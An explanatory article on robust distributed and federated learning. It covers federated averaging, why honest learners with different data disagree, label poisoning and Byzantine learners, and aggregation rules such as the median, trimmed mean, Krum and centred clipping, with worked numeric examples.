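# Combining models learned from different data when some contributors may be corrupted

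## Learners with different data and one shared model

In distributed learning, several parties train a machine-learning model together, and each holds only part of the data. The parties may be phones, companies, machines in a data centre or accounts on a social network. Papers call them clients, workers, nodes, peers or agents, and the word *learner* covers them all. Learners usually don't share their data, because it is private or too large to move. Instead, they share what they compute from it, and these contributions are combined into one result.

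Combining models is difficult because honest learners with different data compute different models, even when every one of them works perfectly. Some contributions may also be wrong because of a program bug, mislabeled records, or an attacker who joined to spoil the result. The standard setting has n learners, of whom up to f may be corrupted, and nobody knows which ones. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, allow for fewer than f corrupted learners but prepare for the full f. The value of f is an assumption, since whoever combines the contributions never sees the data behind them and cannot count the bad ones.

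### What learners compute and what they can send

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that form a vector θ. A loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The local loss Lᵢ(θ) of learner i is the average loss over that learner's data, and training means looking for a θ that makes the loss small. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the learner takes a small step in the opposite direction by replacing θ with θ − γ∇Lᵢ(θ), where γ is the step size.

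Suppose a model has a single parameter, a guess at some quantity, and its loss on each observation is half the squared difference between the guess and that observation. Averaged over a learner's observations, the gradient is the guess minus the observations' average. A learner whose observations average 9 and whose guess starts at 0 has gradient −9. With step size 0.1, its guess moves to 0.9, then to 1.71, and eventually settles at 9. A learner whose observations average 11 settles at 11, so the two learners disagree even though neither has made a mistake.

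A learner can send a gradient, which is a proposal for the next small step, or the parameters it reaches after many steps. It can also send its model's predictions on a shared set of inputs, or a belief, which is a probability distribution over a fixed set of hypotheses, such as 0.7 on one explanation of the data, 0.2 on another and 0.1 on a third. Combining gradients or parameters only makes sense when all learners use a model of the same form. Predictions and beliefs can be combined across different forms of model, as long as the learners share a list of inputs or hypotheses.

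### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the best-known procedure, federated averaging, and the term *federated learning*. One of the motivating cases was the phone keyboard that suggests the next word. What people type is excellent training data, but it includes their passwords and private messages. One round of federated averaging works as follows.

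1. A central server picks a random fraction of the learners and sends each of them the current parameters θ.
2. Each chosen learner splits its data into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch. It may go through its data several times.
3. Each learner sends its new parameters θᵢ back to the server. The data stays where it was.
4. The server computes the weighted average Σ (mᵢ/m) θᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of examples that learner i holds and m is the total for the learners taking part. The result is the new θ, and the next round begins.

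If every learner takes exactly one step on all of its data, sending gradients is equivalent to sending parameters, because the average of the new parameters equals the old parameters minus the step size γ times the average gradient. Learners take extra local steps to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication this way than with an exchange after every step.

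The shared starting point in step 1 matters a good deal. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The averaged network did badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original network. McMahan and colleagues state that corrupted updates are outside the paper's scope, and the average in step 4 has no defence against them.

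### The same exchange between peers

Learners can also work without a server, each keeping its own copy of the model and exchanging parameters only with its neighbours in a network. In each round of the procedure that Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, every learner takes a gradient step on its own data, exchanges the resulting parameters with its neighbours, and replaces its model with a weighted average of its own parameters and theirs. Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning* that the procedures with and without a server use the same averaging step, except that a server computes one average for everybody and peers compute many local ones.

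Peers can move towards agreement by averaging only with their neighbours. Suppose four peers in a ring hold 9, 10, 11 and 10, in that order, and each replaces its number with the average of its own and its two neighbours' numbers. After one exchange they hold about 9.67, 10, 10.33 and 10. The gap between the highest and the lowest has shrunk from 2 to about 0.67, and the mean is still 10. The mean stays the same because the weights applied to each peer's number sum to one across the ring, a property that Peng and colleagues also require of their weights.

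Corrupted learners have more options when there is no trusted machine, because they can send different models to different neighbours instead of a single message to a server. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) allows for this behaviour. Its goal is also more demanding, since the honest peers' models must be both good on average and close to one another.

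### Why the plain average is fragile

Suppose five learners estimate the same quantity. Four honest ones report 9, 10, 10 and 11, and a corrupted one reports 1000. The mean is 208, far from every honest report. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 10.

A report of 1000 is easy to notice, but an attacker can sometimes control the result with a less obvious number. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that under any rule that adds up the contributions with fixed non-zero weights, one corrupted learner that knows the other reports can set the result to any value it chooses. To make the plain average of n reports equal U, it sends n times U minus the sum of the other reports. If the other four learners' reports sum to 40 and the attacker wants an average of 12, it sends 5 × 12 − 40 = 20, which might pass for an unusual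 but honest estimate. Adding honest learners doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only has to send a larger number.

An attacker has far less influence over the median. With honest reports of 9, 10, 10 and 11, the median of the five stays at 10 whatever the fifth learner sends. Blanchard and colleagues note that if f of n learners are corrupted and n is greater than 2f, the median always lies between two values that honest learners reported. This guarantee fails once half or more of the learners are corrupted. Models also have many parameters, and extending the median to vectors takes some work.

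Even when every learner is honest, the median uses the reports less efficiently than the mean does. Vlaski and colleagues stress that a system built on the median therefore needs noticeably more participants to reach the same accuracy. When learners have different data, the median can also discard useful information. Suppose the learner reporting 20 is honest and works with unusual cases. The honest average is then 12, but the median is still 10, which leaves out the information this learner had to add. The server cannot distinguish this case from one in which the learner is corrupted, because it receives the same five numbers in both.

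### Faults, wrong labels and Byzantine behaviour

The word "corrupted" covers accidental faults as well as deliberate attacks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, lists noisy labels, unreliable devices and bugs in the programs that prepare the data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add crashed hardware and slow connections. Such faults have no target, but they can still push the shared model in one direction, for instance when many learners run the same faulty software.

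Label poisoning is deliberate but limited. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a poisoned learner as one that follows the training procedure exactly but has wrong labels on some or all of its examples. The paper gives the example of a large organisation that trains a spam filter on its members' email, where a hacker with a few accounts marks spam as legitimate and otherwise behaves like everyone else. The hacker's gradient is still computed from real emails, which limits how far it can stray. The paper assumes that every poisoned gradient stays within a fixed distance A of the average honest gradient, and proves that this holds for softmax regression, a simple kind of classifier.

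A Byzantine learner, by contrast, may send anything, see everything the honest learners send, and coordinate with other corrupted learners. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019; a reprint of their 1982 paper), in which generals camped around a city must agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. The story represents a computer system in which a faulty component gives conflicting information to different parts of the system.

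A Byzantine learner can also change its behaviour during training. Boudou and colleagues contrast this with data poisoning, which includes label poisoning. A data-poisoning attacker may invent a whole dataset, and may know the honest learners' data distributions, but must fix the dataset before training starts. They show that the guarantees on how well a model performs on new data are strictly worse against Byzantine learners than against data poisoning.

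Many papers assume the Byzantine case because a rule that withstands arbitrary behaviour also withstands bugs and wrong labels. This practice has somewhat blurred the categories. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data is spread over the machines as one possible source of Byzantine failure, but an honest learner with unusual cases also has a biased share of the data.

### The usual goal, and why it is a choice

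If all n learners were honest, a natural goal would be to minimise the average of their local losses. With Byzantine learners present this goal becomes "vacuous", in the word of Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, since a corrupted learner's data can be anything. The usual replacement is to minimise the average loss of the honest learners only:

L_H(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ Lᵢ(θ), summed over the learners i in H,

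where H is the unknown set of honest learners and |H| = n − f. Allouah and colleagues call a procedure (f, ε)-resilient if its final parameters bring L_H to within ε of its lowest possible value despite f corrupted learners. In the example with the report of 1000, the target is 10, the mean of the four honest estimates.

Other goals would be equally coherent, and some give different answers. The original form of federated averaging weights each learner by its number of examples. If the learner that reports 9 holds 700 examples and the other three honest learners hold 100 each, the target moves from 10 to 9.4. A corrupted learner can exploit this weighting by lying about how much data it has. Boudou and colleagues consider the loss on future data from the honest learners' distributions, whereas Allouah and colleagues consider the loss on the data already in hand.

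An average can also fit one learner badly. With honest estimates of 9, 10, 10 and 15, the average loss is lowest at 11, but choosing 12 would minimize the largest loss any learner has. Alternatively, each learner could train its own model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss a version in which each personal model is penalized for differing from the average of them all, and show how to rewrite it as a search for one common θ with altered local losses.

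Defining the set H also requires a decision. A clinic that follows an older diagnostic convention could count as honest or corrupted, depending on the standard used to judge its labels. Whether its loss belongs in the average depends on what the model is for, and no aggregation rule can settle that.

The five positions on how to combine models in this setting rest on different assumptions. Limiting outlying contributions depends on corrupted learners being a minority and honest contributions being fairly close together. Testing contributions against trusted data requires whoever combines the models to have clean, representative data, which Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, say is often missing in practice. Keeping the average depends on corruption being mild, as with wrong labels, so that there is a limit to how far any single contribution can stray. Combining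 beliefs instead of parameters requires all learners to weigh the same fixed set of hypotheses. Keeping several models makes sense if nobody needs a single common answer and learners can find enough others with data like their own.

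## Why honest learners reach different models

Suppose the true relation between an input x and an output y is y = x², and two honest learners each fit a straight line to their own data. Learner A has the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its line is y = x. Learner B has the points (2, 4) and (3, 9), so its line is y = 5x − 6. Each line fits its learner's data exactly.

A server that averages the slopes and the intercepts gets 3x − 3, whereas a single learner with all four points would get 3x − 1 by least squares. Over those points, the squared errors sum to 20 for the averaged line and 4 for the pooled line, so averaging finished models differs from learning on all the data. The average gives both intercepts the same weight, although learner A observes the height of the line at x = 0 directly and learner B's value of −6 is an extrapolation from x = 2 and x = 3.

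The learners can reach 3x − 1 if they exchange gradients after every step. Since each holds two points, the average of their gradients is the gradient of the loss over all four points, and small steps against it lead to the pooled fit. Their own gradients still differ at that fit. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the gradient for the slope is 0.5 for learner A and −0.5 for learner B, so a slightly flatter line would reduce A's loss and a slightly steeper one would reduce B's.

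### Small samples

Learners whose data come from the same distribution can still reach different models because they hold different examples. If single observations have a standard deviation of 10 and each learner averages 25 of them, the averages have a standard deviation of 2, and two learners typically differ by nearly 3. With 2,500 observations each, a hundred times as many, the typical difference falls by a factor of ten, to about 0.3. More data therefore removes this kind of disagreement, but slowly. Communication improves the shared result because an average over many learners uses all their examples.

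Learners also add noise when they compute gradients on small batches of their data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that larger batches solve this problem when all learners have similar data. When each learner holds different classes, larger batches don't make the gradients more alike. A simulation with only honest learners can therefore be used to check whether sampling noise is the main cause of the differences. If the gradients stay far apart as the batches grow, it is not.

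### Different inputs, label frequencies and labelling rules

*Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) lists five ways learners' data can differ. Learners may have different amounts of data, different label frequencies, different inputs, different-looking inputs for the same label, or different labels for the same input. A difference in amount alone does little harm except to make the smaller learners' results noisier.

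The two lines differ because the learners had different inputs. Both learners' data follow y = x², but a straight line cannot fit a curve, so the best line depends on where the data lie. A thousand more points at the same values of x would change neither line. If each learner instead fitted a parabola to points at three different values of x, both would recover y = x² and agree everywhere. More data can therefore remove disagreement caused by different inputs, provided that the model is flexible enough to fit the true relation and each learner's data are varied enough to identify it.

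Differences in label frequencies cause learners to disagree even when each has a perfect model of its own data. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. At a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with a positive result has a 90% chance of being ill. At a clinic where 5% are ill, the chance is about 32%. Each clinic's model is right for its own patients, and collecting more data at each clinic only makes its estimate more precise. If the clinics are equally large, a model trained on both sets of patients would give 77%, which is right for neither. The clinics can reach a common answer by communicating, but their illness rates will still differ.

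When learners label the same input differently, no function of that input can fit them all. If half the learners mark a slang use of "sick" as praise and the other half mark it as a complaint, a shared model will give praise a probability near 50%, which fits neither group. Neither more data nor more communication resolves the conflict. Learners could record which convention they follow and give it to the model as an extra input, or keep separate models.

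Real datasets mix these causes. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data affect federated learning, describes FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. The writers have different handwriting and contribute very different amounts of data. The review also gives the example of cities that train a shared traffic model on camera images, where one city has many tuk-tuks and another mostly cars.

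### Data that leave a parameter undetermined

Some data contain no information about a parameter. Allouah and colleagues give a minimal case in which the model predicts θ times the input and the loss is half the squared error. One learner holds a single example with input 1 and output 0, so its best θ is 0. The other holds a single example with input 0 and output 1. Its prediction is 0 whatever θ is, so its gradient is always 0 and its θ stays at the starting value.

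If both start at θ = 100 and average only after training, they get 50, even though the only evidence about θ favours 0, because one of the two values averaged is still the arbitrary starting value. Each further round of training and averaging halves the error, so θ is about 0.1 after ten rounds in total. More data helps only if it is informative. A million more examples with input 0 would leave θ undetermined, but one example with any other input would be enough to determine it.

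When a model has several parameters, the data may determine some combinations of them and leave others undetermined. For example, a learner whose only data point is (2, 4) can fit any line through it. Gradient descent ends at 1.6x + 0.8 if it starts from slope 0 and intercept 0, but at 2.6x − 1.2 if it starts from slope 5 and intercept 0. Two honest learners with identical data can therefore send different models because they started from different parameter values.

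A missing class has a stronger effect in the usual kind of classifier, which divides a total probability of one among the classes. A learner with no pictures of cats still sends an update that lowers the cat score, because training on each picture of something else moves probability from cats to the correct class.

### Drift during local training

During the local steps of federated averaging, each learner's model moves towards the minimum of that learner's own loss, which is called client drift. If learner A's gradient is θ and learner B's is 4(θ − 10), A's loss is lowest at θ = 0 and B's at θ = 10. The average of the two losses is lowest at θ = 8, closer to B's minimum, because B's gradient changes four times as fast as A's.

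With a step size of 0.1, the shared parameter settles at 8 if the learners average after every step, at about 6.9 if they average after every five steps, and at about 5.3 if they average after every twenty. If both finish training before each average, the result is 5, the midpoint between their separate answers. Likewise, for the two straight lines, one step per round leads to 3x − 1 and complete local training leads to 3x − 3.

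Further rounds don't correct drift, because the shared parameter has already settled at the wrong value. If the learners' true losses differ, more data doesn't correct it either. Averaging more often does, but it requires more communication. Smaller steps also help, but they make training take longer. With a step size of 0.01 and five local steps, the shared parameter settles at about 7.9.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) mentions two methods that reduce drift without an exchange after every step. FedProx adds a penalty to each local loss that grows with the distance from the shared model. If the penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance and both learners train to completion in every round, the shared model in the example settles at about 6.2 for λ = 1 and 7.6 for λ = 10. A larger penalty also makes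 the shared model move less in each round. SCAFFOLD corrects the gradient in every local step by subtracting an estimate of the learner's own gradient at the shared model and adding an estimate of the average gradient there. With exact estimates, the shared model settles at 8 for any number of local steps, but the learners must exchange gradient information as well as parameters.

### The same function with its parameters in a different order

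A neural network computes intermediate values in its hidden units and combines them into an output. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the order of the parameters and leaves the function as it was. Take a network with one input and two hidden units that computes

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

The network computes the absolute value of x whether w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 or w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. Averaging these two versions sets both weights to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, so networks trained separately from different random parameters are unlikely to end up with the same order.

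More data can't help, since both networks already compute the right function. Learners that start from the same parameters and average them early and frequently have less opportunity to assign different roles to the same hidden unit. This may be why McMahan and colleagues could usefully average two digit-recognising networks only when both had started from the same parameters. For networks that have already trained apart, a server could try to match their hidden units before averaging them.

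The mismatch also affects any rule that judges contributions by the distance between their parameters. The parameters of the two networks above are about 2.8 apart, but the networks make identical predictions on every input. Comparing their predictions on shared inputs would therefore show full agreement.

### Measuring disagreement through gradients

Theoretical work usually measures heterogeneity at a shared θ, where it compares the gradients that honest learners would send. Allouah and colleagues use the name G-gradient dissimilarity for the assumption that, for every θ,

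(1/|H|) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G², summed over the learners i in H.

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients, meaning their average squared distance from the honest average. The assumption requires a single number G² that bounds this spread at every θ.

The uniform bound fails in the two-learner example with inputs 1 and 0. The gradients are θ and 0, and each lies at a distance of |θ|/2 from their average, θ/2. The spread is therefore θ²/4, which no fixed G² can bound for all θ. This example is ordinary least-squares regression with one parameter and two data points, so a theory that needs the uniform bound excludes some of the simplest learning problems.

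(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity lets the spread grow with the average gradient:

(1/|H|) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖².

In the example, the squared norm of the average gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. The average gradient is zero at the best shared model, so G² must cover any disagreement that remains there. B² limits how fast the disagreement may grow as θ moves away from that point. The learners in this example agree at θ = 0, but at any other θ only one of them has a nonzero gradient.

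For least squares, the uniform bound fails when the learners' local losses differ in curvature, because one learner's gradient then grows faster than another's. Toso and colleagues write that it fails whenever the learners' data distributions differ, which is slightly too strong. For example, if two learners' observations average 9 and 11 and each fits a single number θ, their gradients are θ − 9 and θ − 11, and the spread is 1 at every θ.

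For convex local losses, Allouah and colleagues give values that always satisfy the condition, under mild assumptions on the average loss:

G² = (2/|H|) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ*)‖² and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

Here θ* is the best shared model and L_max is the largest curvature of any honest learner's loss. For least squares, μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. The two straight lines have gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 at the pooled fit, so G² is 0.5, and the formula for B² gives about 49. If the learners measure x from the midpoint 1.5 instead of from 0, they can still fit the same lines and G² is still 0.5, but the formula gives a B² of about 3.3. B therefore depends partly on how the model is written down. This matters because the guarantees for robust methods weaken as G and B grow. Allouah and colleagues also report that tight values are hard to find even for a simple digit classifier, so they use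 a heuristic estimate.

### How the spread divides in regression

G and B summarise disagreement without explaining it. Toso and colleagues instead derive the spread from a model of how the data arise. Each honest learner i has its own true parameters θᵢ*, and its outputs equal θᵢ* times the inputs plus random noise. In every round each learner draws τ new examples and sends the gradient of its mean squared error. That gradient is

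2(θ − θᵢ*)Sᵢ − noise,

where Sᵢ is the average of XXᵀ over the learner's inputs X in that round. The analysis assumes that every learner's inputs are equally spread in all directions, so that Sᵢ approaches the identity matrix as τ grows.

With unlimited data, Sᵢ is the identity and the noise term vanishes, so the gradients of learners i and j differ by 2(θⱼ* − θᵢ*) for any θ. With limited data, the noise doesn't cancel completely, and Sᵢ varies slightly between learners. This variation multiplies the distance between θ and the true parameters, so it matters most early in training, when θ is still far from them.

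Averaged over T rounds, the spread is at most a constant times

Γ + ω²Δ/T + R²σ²(dq + log(2|H|T/δ))/τ,

with probability at least 1 − δ, once τ is large enough. The three terms have separate meanings.

- Γ is the average of ‖θᵢ* − θⱼ*‖² over all pairs of honest learners. It is the disagreement between their true parameters, and neither more data nor more rounds reduces it.
- ω²Δ/T is the effect of initialisation. Δ is how far the honest loss at the start lies above its minimum, and ω² shrinks roughly as 1/τ. The term falls with more rounds and with larger batches.
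- The last term is finite-sample error. It grows with the size R of the inputs, the noise level σ and the numbers d and q of inputs and outputs, and it falls roughly as 1/τ.

Suppose two learners have true slopes of 2 and 4. Then Γ is 2, and with unlimited data one gradient is 2 above the average and the other is 2 below it in every round, so the spread stays at 4. In terms of G and B, G² consists of Γ and the finite-sample error, and B² is ω², which larger batches can make arbitrarily small. Toso and colleagues use this to prove that robust training converges once batches are large enough.

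The assumption about inputs rules out one of the main causes of disagreement. It excludes the two straight lines, whose learners have different inputs, and the example with inputs 1 and 0. Toso and colleagues note that learners who know how their inputs vary can rescale them to meet the assumption. But if each learner uses its own scale, the true parameters change too. For example, two learners might share the rule y = 2x, one with inputs of typical size 1 and the other with inputs of typical size 3. After rescaling, their slopes would be 2 and 6, so the difference in inputs would become a difference in true parameters and add to Γ.

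Toso and colleagues also make the strong assumption that learners get new examples in every round. A hospital with a fixed set of patient records reuses the same ones, so its sampling error doesn't average out over the rounds. They leave fixed datasets to future work, as well as multiple local steps, so the decomposition doesn't cover client drift.

The result also extends to nonlinear models, under further conditions that include a common input distribution for all honest learners. In this case, Γ measures the average squared difference between the learners' true functions instead of their parameters, so two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units would add nothing to it. The number of new examples needed per round now grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a large network would need a great many.

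### Accuracy lost when every learner is honest

To measure how much heterogeneity harms performance, researchers usually divide a standard dataset unevenly among simulated learners. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave each of 100 learners 500 images and drew each learner's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to one.

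For each learner, they drew ten class shares from Dir(αp), where p lists the overall class frequencies, here 10% each. A larger α keeps a learner's shares closer to p. The standard deviation of a class share is √(0.09/(1 + α)), which is about 3 percentage points for α = 100 and 21 points for α = 1. As α approaches 0, the standard deviation approaches 30 points, and in that limit each learner holds images of only one class.

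Training on all the data in one place gave an accuracy of 86.0%, while plain federated averaging fell to 30.1% in the most skewed settings. Hsu and colleagues found that most of the change occurred at low α, where nearly all of each learner's data belongs to a single class. Training was also more erratic at low α, and good results required a more carefully chosen step size.

Heterogeneity was only one cause of the lost accuracy in these runs. In some of them, only five of the 100 learners took part in each round, and five learners with one class each cover at most half of the ten classes. The server's model then moves towards whichever classes are present. Hsu and colleagues reduced the problem with momentum, in which the server adds a decaying sum of earlier updates to each new one. Accuracy in the most skewed settings rose to 76.9%. The learners' data hadn't changed, so much of the lost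 accuracy was due to how the server combined the updates over time.

Hsu and colleagues also found that more frequent averaging didn't always improve accuracy when the number of rounds was fixed. This is consistent with the account of drift, because taking fewer local steps per round reduces the total amount of training, which can outweigh the benefit of keeping the models closer together.

In an experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, 20 learners sent gradients instead of separately trained models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, plain averaging reached 98.79% accuracy when the learners had similar data and 98.75% when they did not. These results should be close, because the average of gradients computed at a shared model points in the direction that training on all the data would take. However, MNIST is an easy task. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections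 in Federated Learning* (2026) found that stronger label skew reduced both accuracy and speed on CIFAR-10, but made only a slight difference on MNIST until each learner had a single label.

Other experiments on CIFAR-10 give very different figures for the loss of accuracy. *Prediction-space knowledge markets for communication-efficient federated learning on multimedia tasks* (2025) reports that the accuracy of federated averaging with a small network dropped to about 36% at α = 0.1 and was much higher at α = 0.5 and 1.0. A method that shares predictions instead of parameters reached about 49% at α = 0.1, but federated averaging overtook it once the skew was milder.

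*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports a smaller decline with a larger network and ten learners. With no corrupted learners, accuracy was 91.0% on an even split and fell to 89.6%, 87.2% and 84.2% at α = 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Their method gives more weight to updates that agree with a gradient computed on trusted data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of heterogeneity on a plain average.

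Some published gaps between federated and centralized training reflect more than differences in the learners' data. *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) tested three-dimensional shape recognition with five learners whose data had different mixes of labels. Federated averaging reached 58.51%, against 92.26% for training in one place. The learners had only 20 rounds, with five passes over their data in each, so part of the gap may reflect short training and drift. FedNova, which adjusts for differences in the amount of local training, reached 76.32%. On a second, clinical dataset, it did worse than federated averaging (50.83% against 69.58%), so the better method depended on the task.

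Label skew does more harm in these tests than other differences between learners' data. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) found that one class per learner was the hardest setting, while differences in inputs or in the amount of data had little influence on the accuracy of federated averaging. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025), federated averaging needed four or five rounds to come within 90% of its best accuracy on CIFAR-10, however much the inputs differed. Differences in inputs matter less here than in the example with two straight lines because a neural network, like the parabola, is flexible enough to fit many kinds of input at once.

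The way the data are divided matters as much as the amount of skew. Nguyen and colleagues collected results for one type of network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 40 of 200 learners taking part in each round. Accuracy was 61.2% with a strongly skewed Dirichlet split and 18.5% when each learner had at most two classes. The same α can also describe different degrees of skew in two papers, because many papers divide each class among the learners instead of drawing a mix of classes for each learner, which also gives the learners different amounts of data.

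In their review, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a Dirichlet split with a fixed α often makes training look faster and smoother than it is in real use. Such a split varies label frequencies but leaves out features of real populations, such as a few learners holding most of the data or learners dropping out and returning. They recommend keeping the natural boundaries between writers, hospitals or users wherever a dataset records them, and using Dirichlet splits for controlled comparisons.

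## The case for limiting outlying contributions

One response to Byzantine learners is an aggregation rule that limits how far any contribution can move the result. The limit has to apply to honest learners as well, because it isn't known which learners are honest.

A small example can be used to compare the rules. Four honest learners send the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), which could be gradients for a model with two parameters, and a corrupted learner sends (10, 10), so n = 5 and f = 1. The mean of the honest vectors is (0.75, 0.75), while the plain mean of all five is (2.6, 2.6).

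### Medians and trimmed means

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values for each parameter. In the example, both coordinates have the sorted values 0, 0, 1, 2 and 10, so the median is (1, 1). The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Here it averages 0, 1 and 2 for each coordinate, which also gives (1, 1).

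The median and the trimmed mean both need n > 2f, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number that may be corrupted. If a corrupted value survives the trimming, at least one honest value was dropped above it and another below it, so it lies within the range of the honest values. Both rules need little computation, since the server's work is roughly proportional to n times the number of parameters. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean needs a value for f, and setting it too low lets corrupted numbers into the average.

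Taking the median of each parameter separately can discard honest updates. Suppose three honest learners send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each has examples that concern a different parameter. The median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change, whereas the mean would apply a third of each update.

### Rules that compare whole vectors

The geometric median is the point v with the smallest sum of distances Σ‖v − xᵢ‖ to the contributions xᵢ. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a contribution's pull on it grows with distance. Under the geometric median, every contribution pulls equally hard, however far away it is. In the example, the geometric median is about (0.79, 0.79), and it would stay there if the corrupted vector were (1000, 1000), because that vector would still pull in the same direction.

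The geometric median requires that fewer than half of the contributors be corrupted (n > 2f, where f of the n contributors are corrupted), and it has no closed formula. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the usual approximation, the Weiszfeld algorithm, which repeatedly computes a weighted average and gives distant vectors less weight. Each pass takes about as much computation as a plain average.

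Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the contributions unchanged. It works in three steps.

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others.
3. It returns the vector with the smallest total.

In the example, each vector is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The squared distances total 2 for (0, 0), 3 for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), 10 for (2, 2) and 309 for (10, 10), so Krum picks (0, 0). Its guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, and the number of distances grows with n². Because the output is a single learner's vector, the server loses the other honest learners' contributions and keeps all of that learner's sampling noise.

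Centred clipping starts from a guess v and shortens every contribution's difference from v to at most a radius τ before averaging:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

With v = (0, 0) and τ = 2, the three vectors nearest to v stay as they are, while (2, 2) and (10, 10) both shrink to (1.41, 1.41), so the new value is (0.77, 0.77). One step takes little more computation than a plain average. The good result here is partly luck, though. If the server repeats the step, the value moves to (1.10, 1.10), because the corrupted vector contributes the full length of 2 at every step.

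The main difficulty is choosing the radius τ. With τ = 10, the repeated procedure ends at about (2.5, 2.5), close to the plain mean. With a very small τ, it ends at the geometric median.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which is quadratic up to a distance τ and linear beyond it. Because the loss keeps rising, even a distant outlier still biases the result, and this bias grows with heterogeneity and with the share of corrupted learners. They propose a loss that is constant beyond τ, so that vectors farther away than τ have no effect.

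Starting from the median (1, 1) with τ = 2, this rule ignores (10, 10) and converges to the mean of the honest vectors. Starting from (0, 0) with the same radius, it also ignores the honest vector (2, 2) and ends at (0.33, 0.33). The radius in Wang and colleagues' theory is large enough to avoid this, but it depends on the mean and spread of the honest vectors, which the server has to estimate. In their tests on three image datasets, the rule outperformed the competing methods in most cases, and it still worked when the server assumed that about half the learners were corrupted.

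### A common measure of robustness

Results on five vectors can't rank the rules, because another attack would give different ones. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a worst-case measure. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summed over i in S,

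where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The right side is κ times the spread of S. If the honest learners all agree, the spread is zero and the rule must return exactly what they sent.

In the example, the spread of the honest vectors is 1.375. The median's squared distance from the honest mean is 0.125, which is 0.09 times the spread. But the bound has to hold for every set S, since any four of the five learners might be the honest ones. If (0, 0) were the corrupted vector and (10, 10) an honest one, the honest mean would be (3.25, 3.25). The median would still be (1, 1), and its squared distance from the honest mean would be 0.32 times the new spread. The median's κ is therefore at least 0.32.

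The table compares the rules on the example and gives their proven values of κ. Wang and colleagues list the formulas for κ, and the one for centred clipping holds when the radius is set according to their theory.

| Rule | Result in the example | Squared error ÷ honest spread | Proven κ | κ with 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (2.6, 2.6) | 4.98 | none | none |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 1) | 0.09 | 4(1 + f/(n−2f))² | 5.1 |
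| Geometric median | (0.79, 0.79) | 0.002 | 4(1 + f/(n−2f))² | 5.1 |
| Krum | (0, 0) | 0.82 | 6(1 + f/(n−2f)) | 6.8 |
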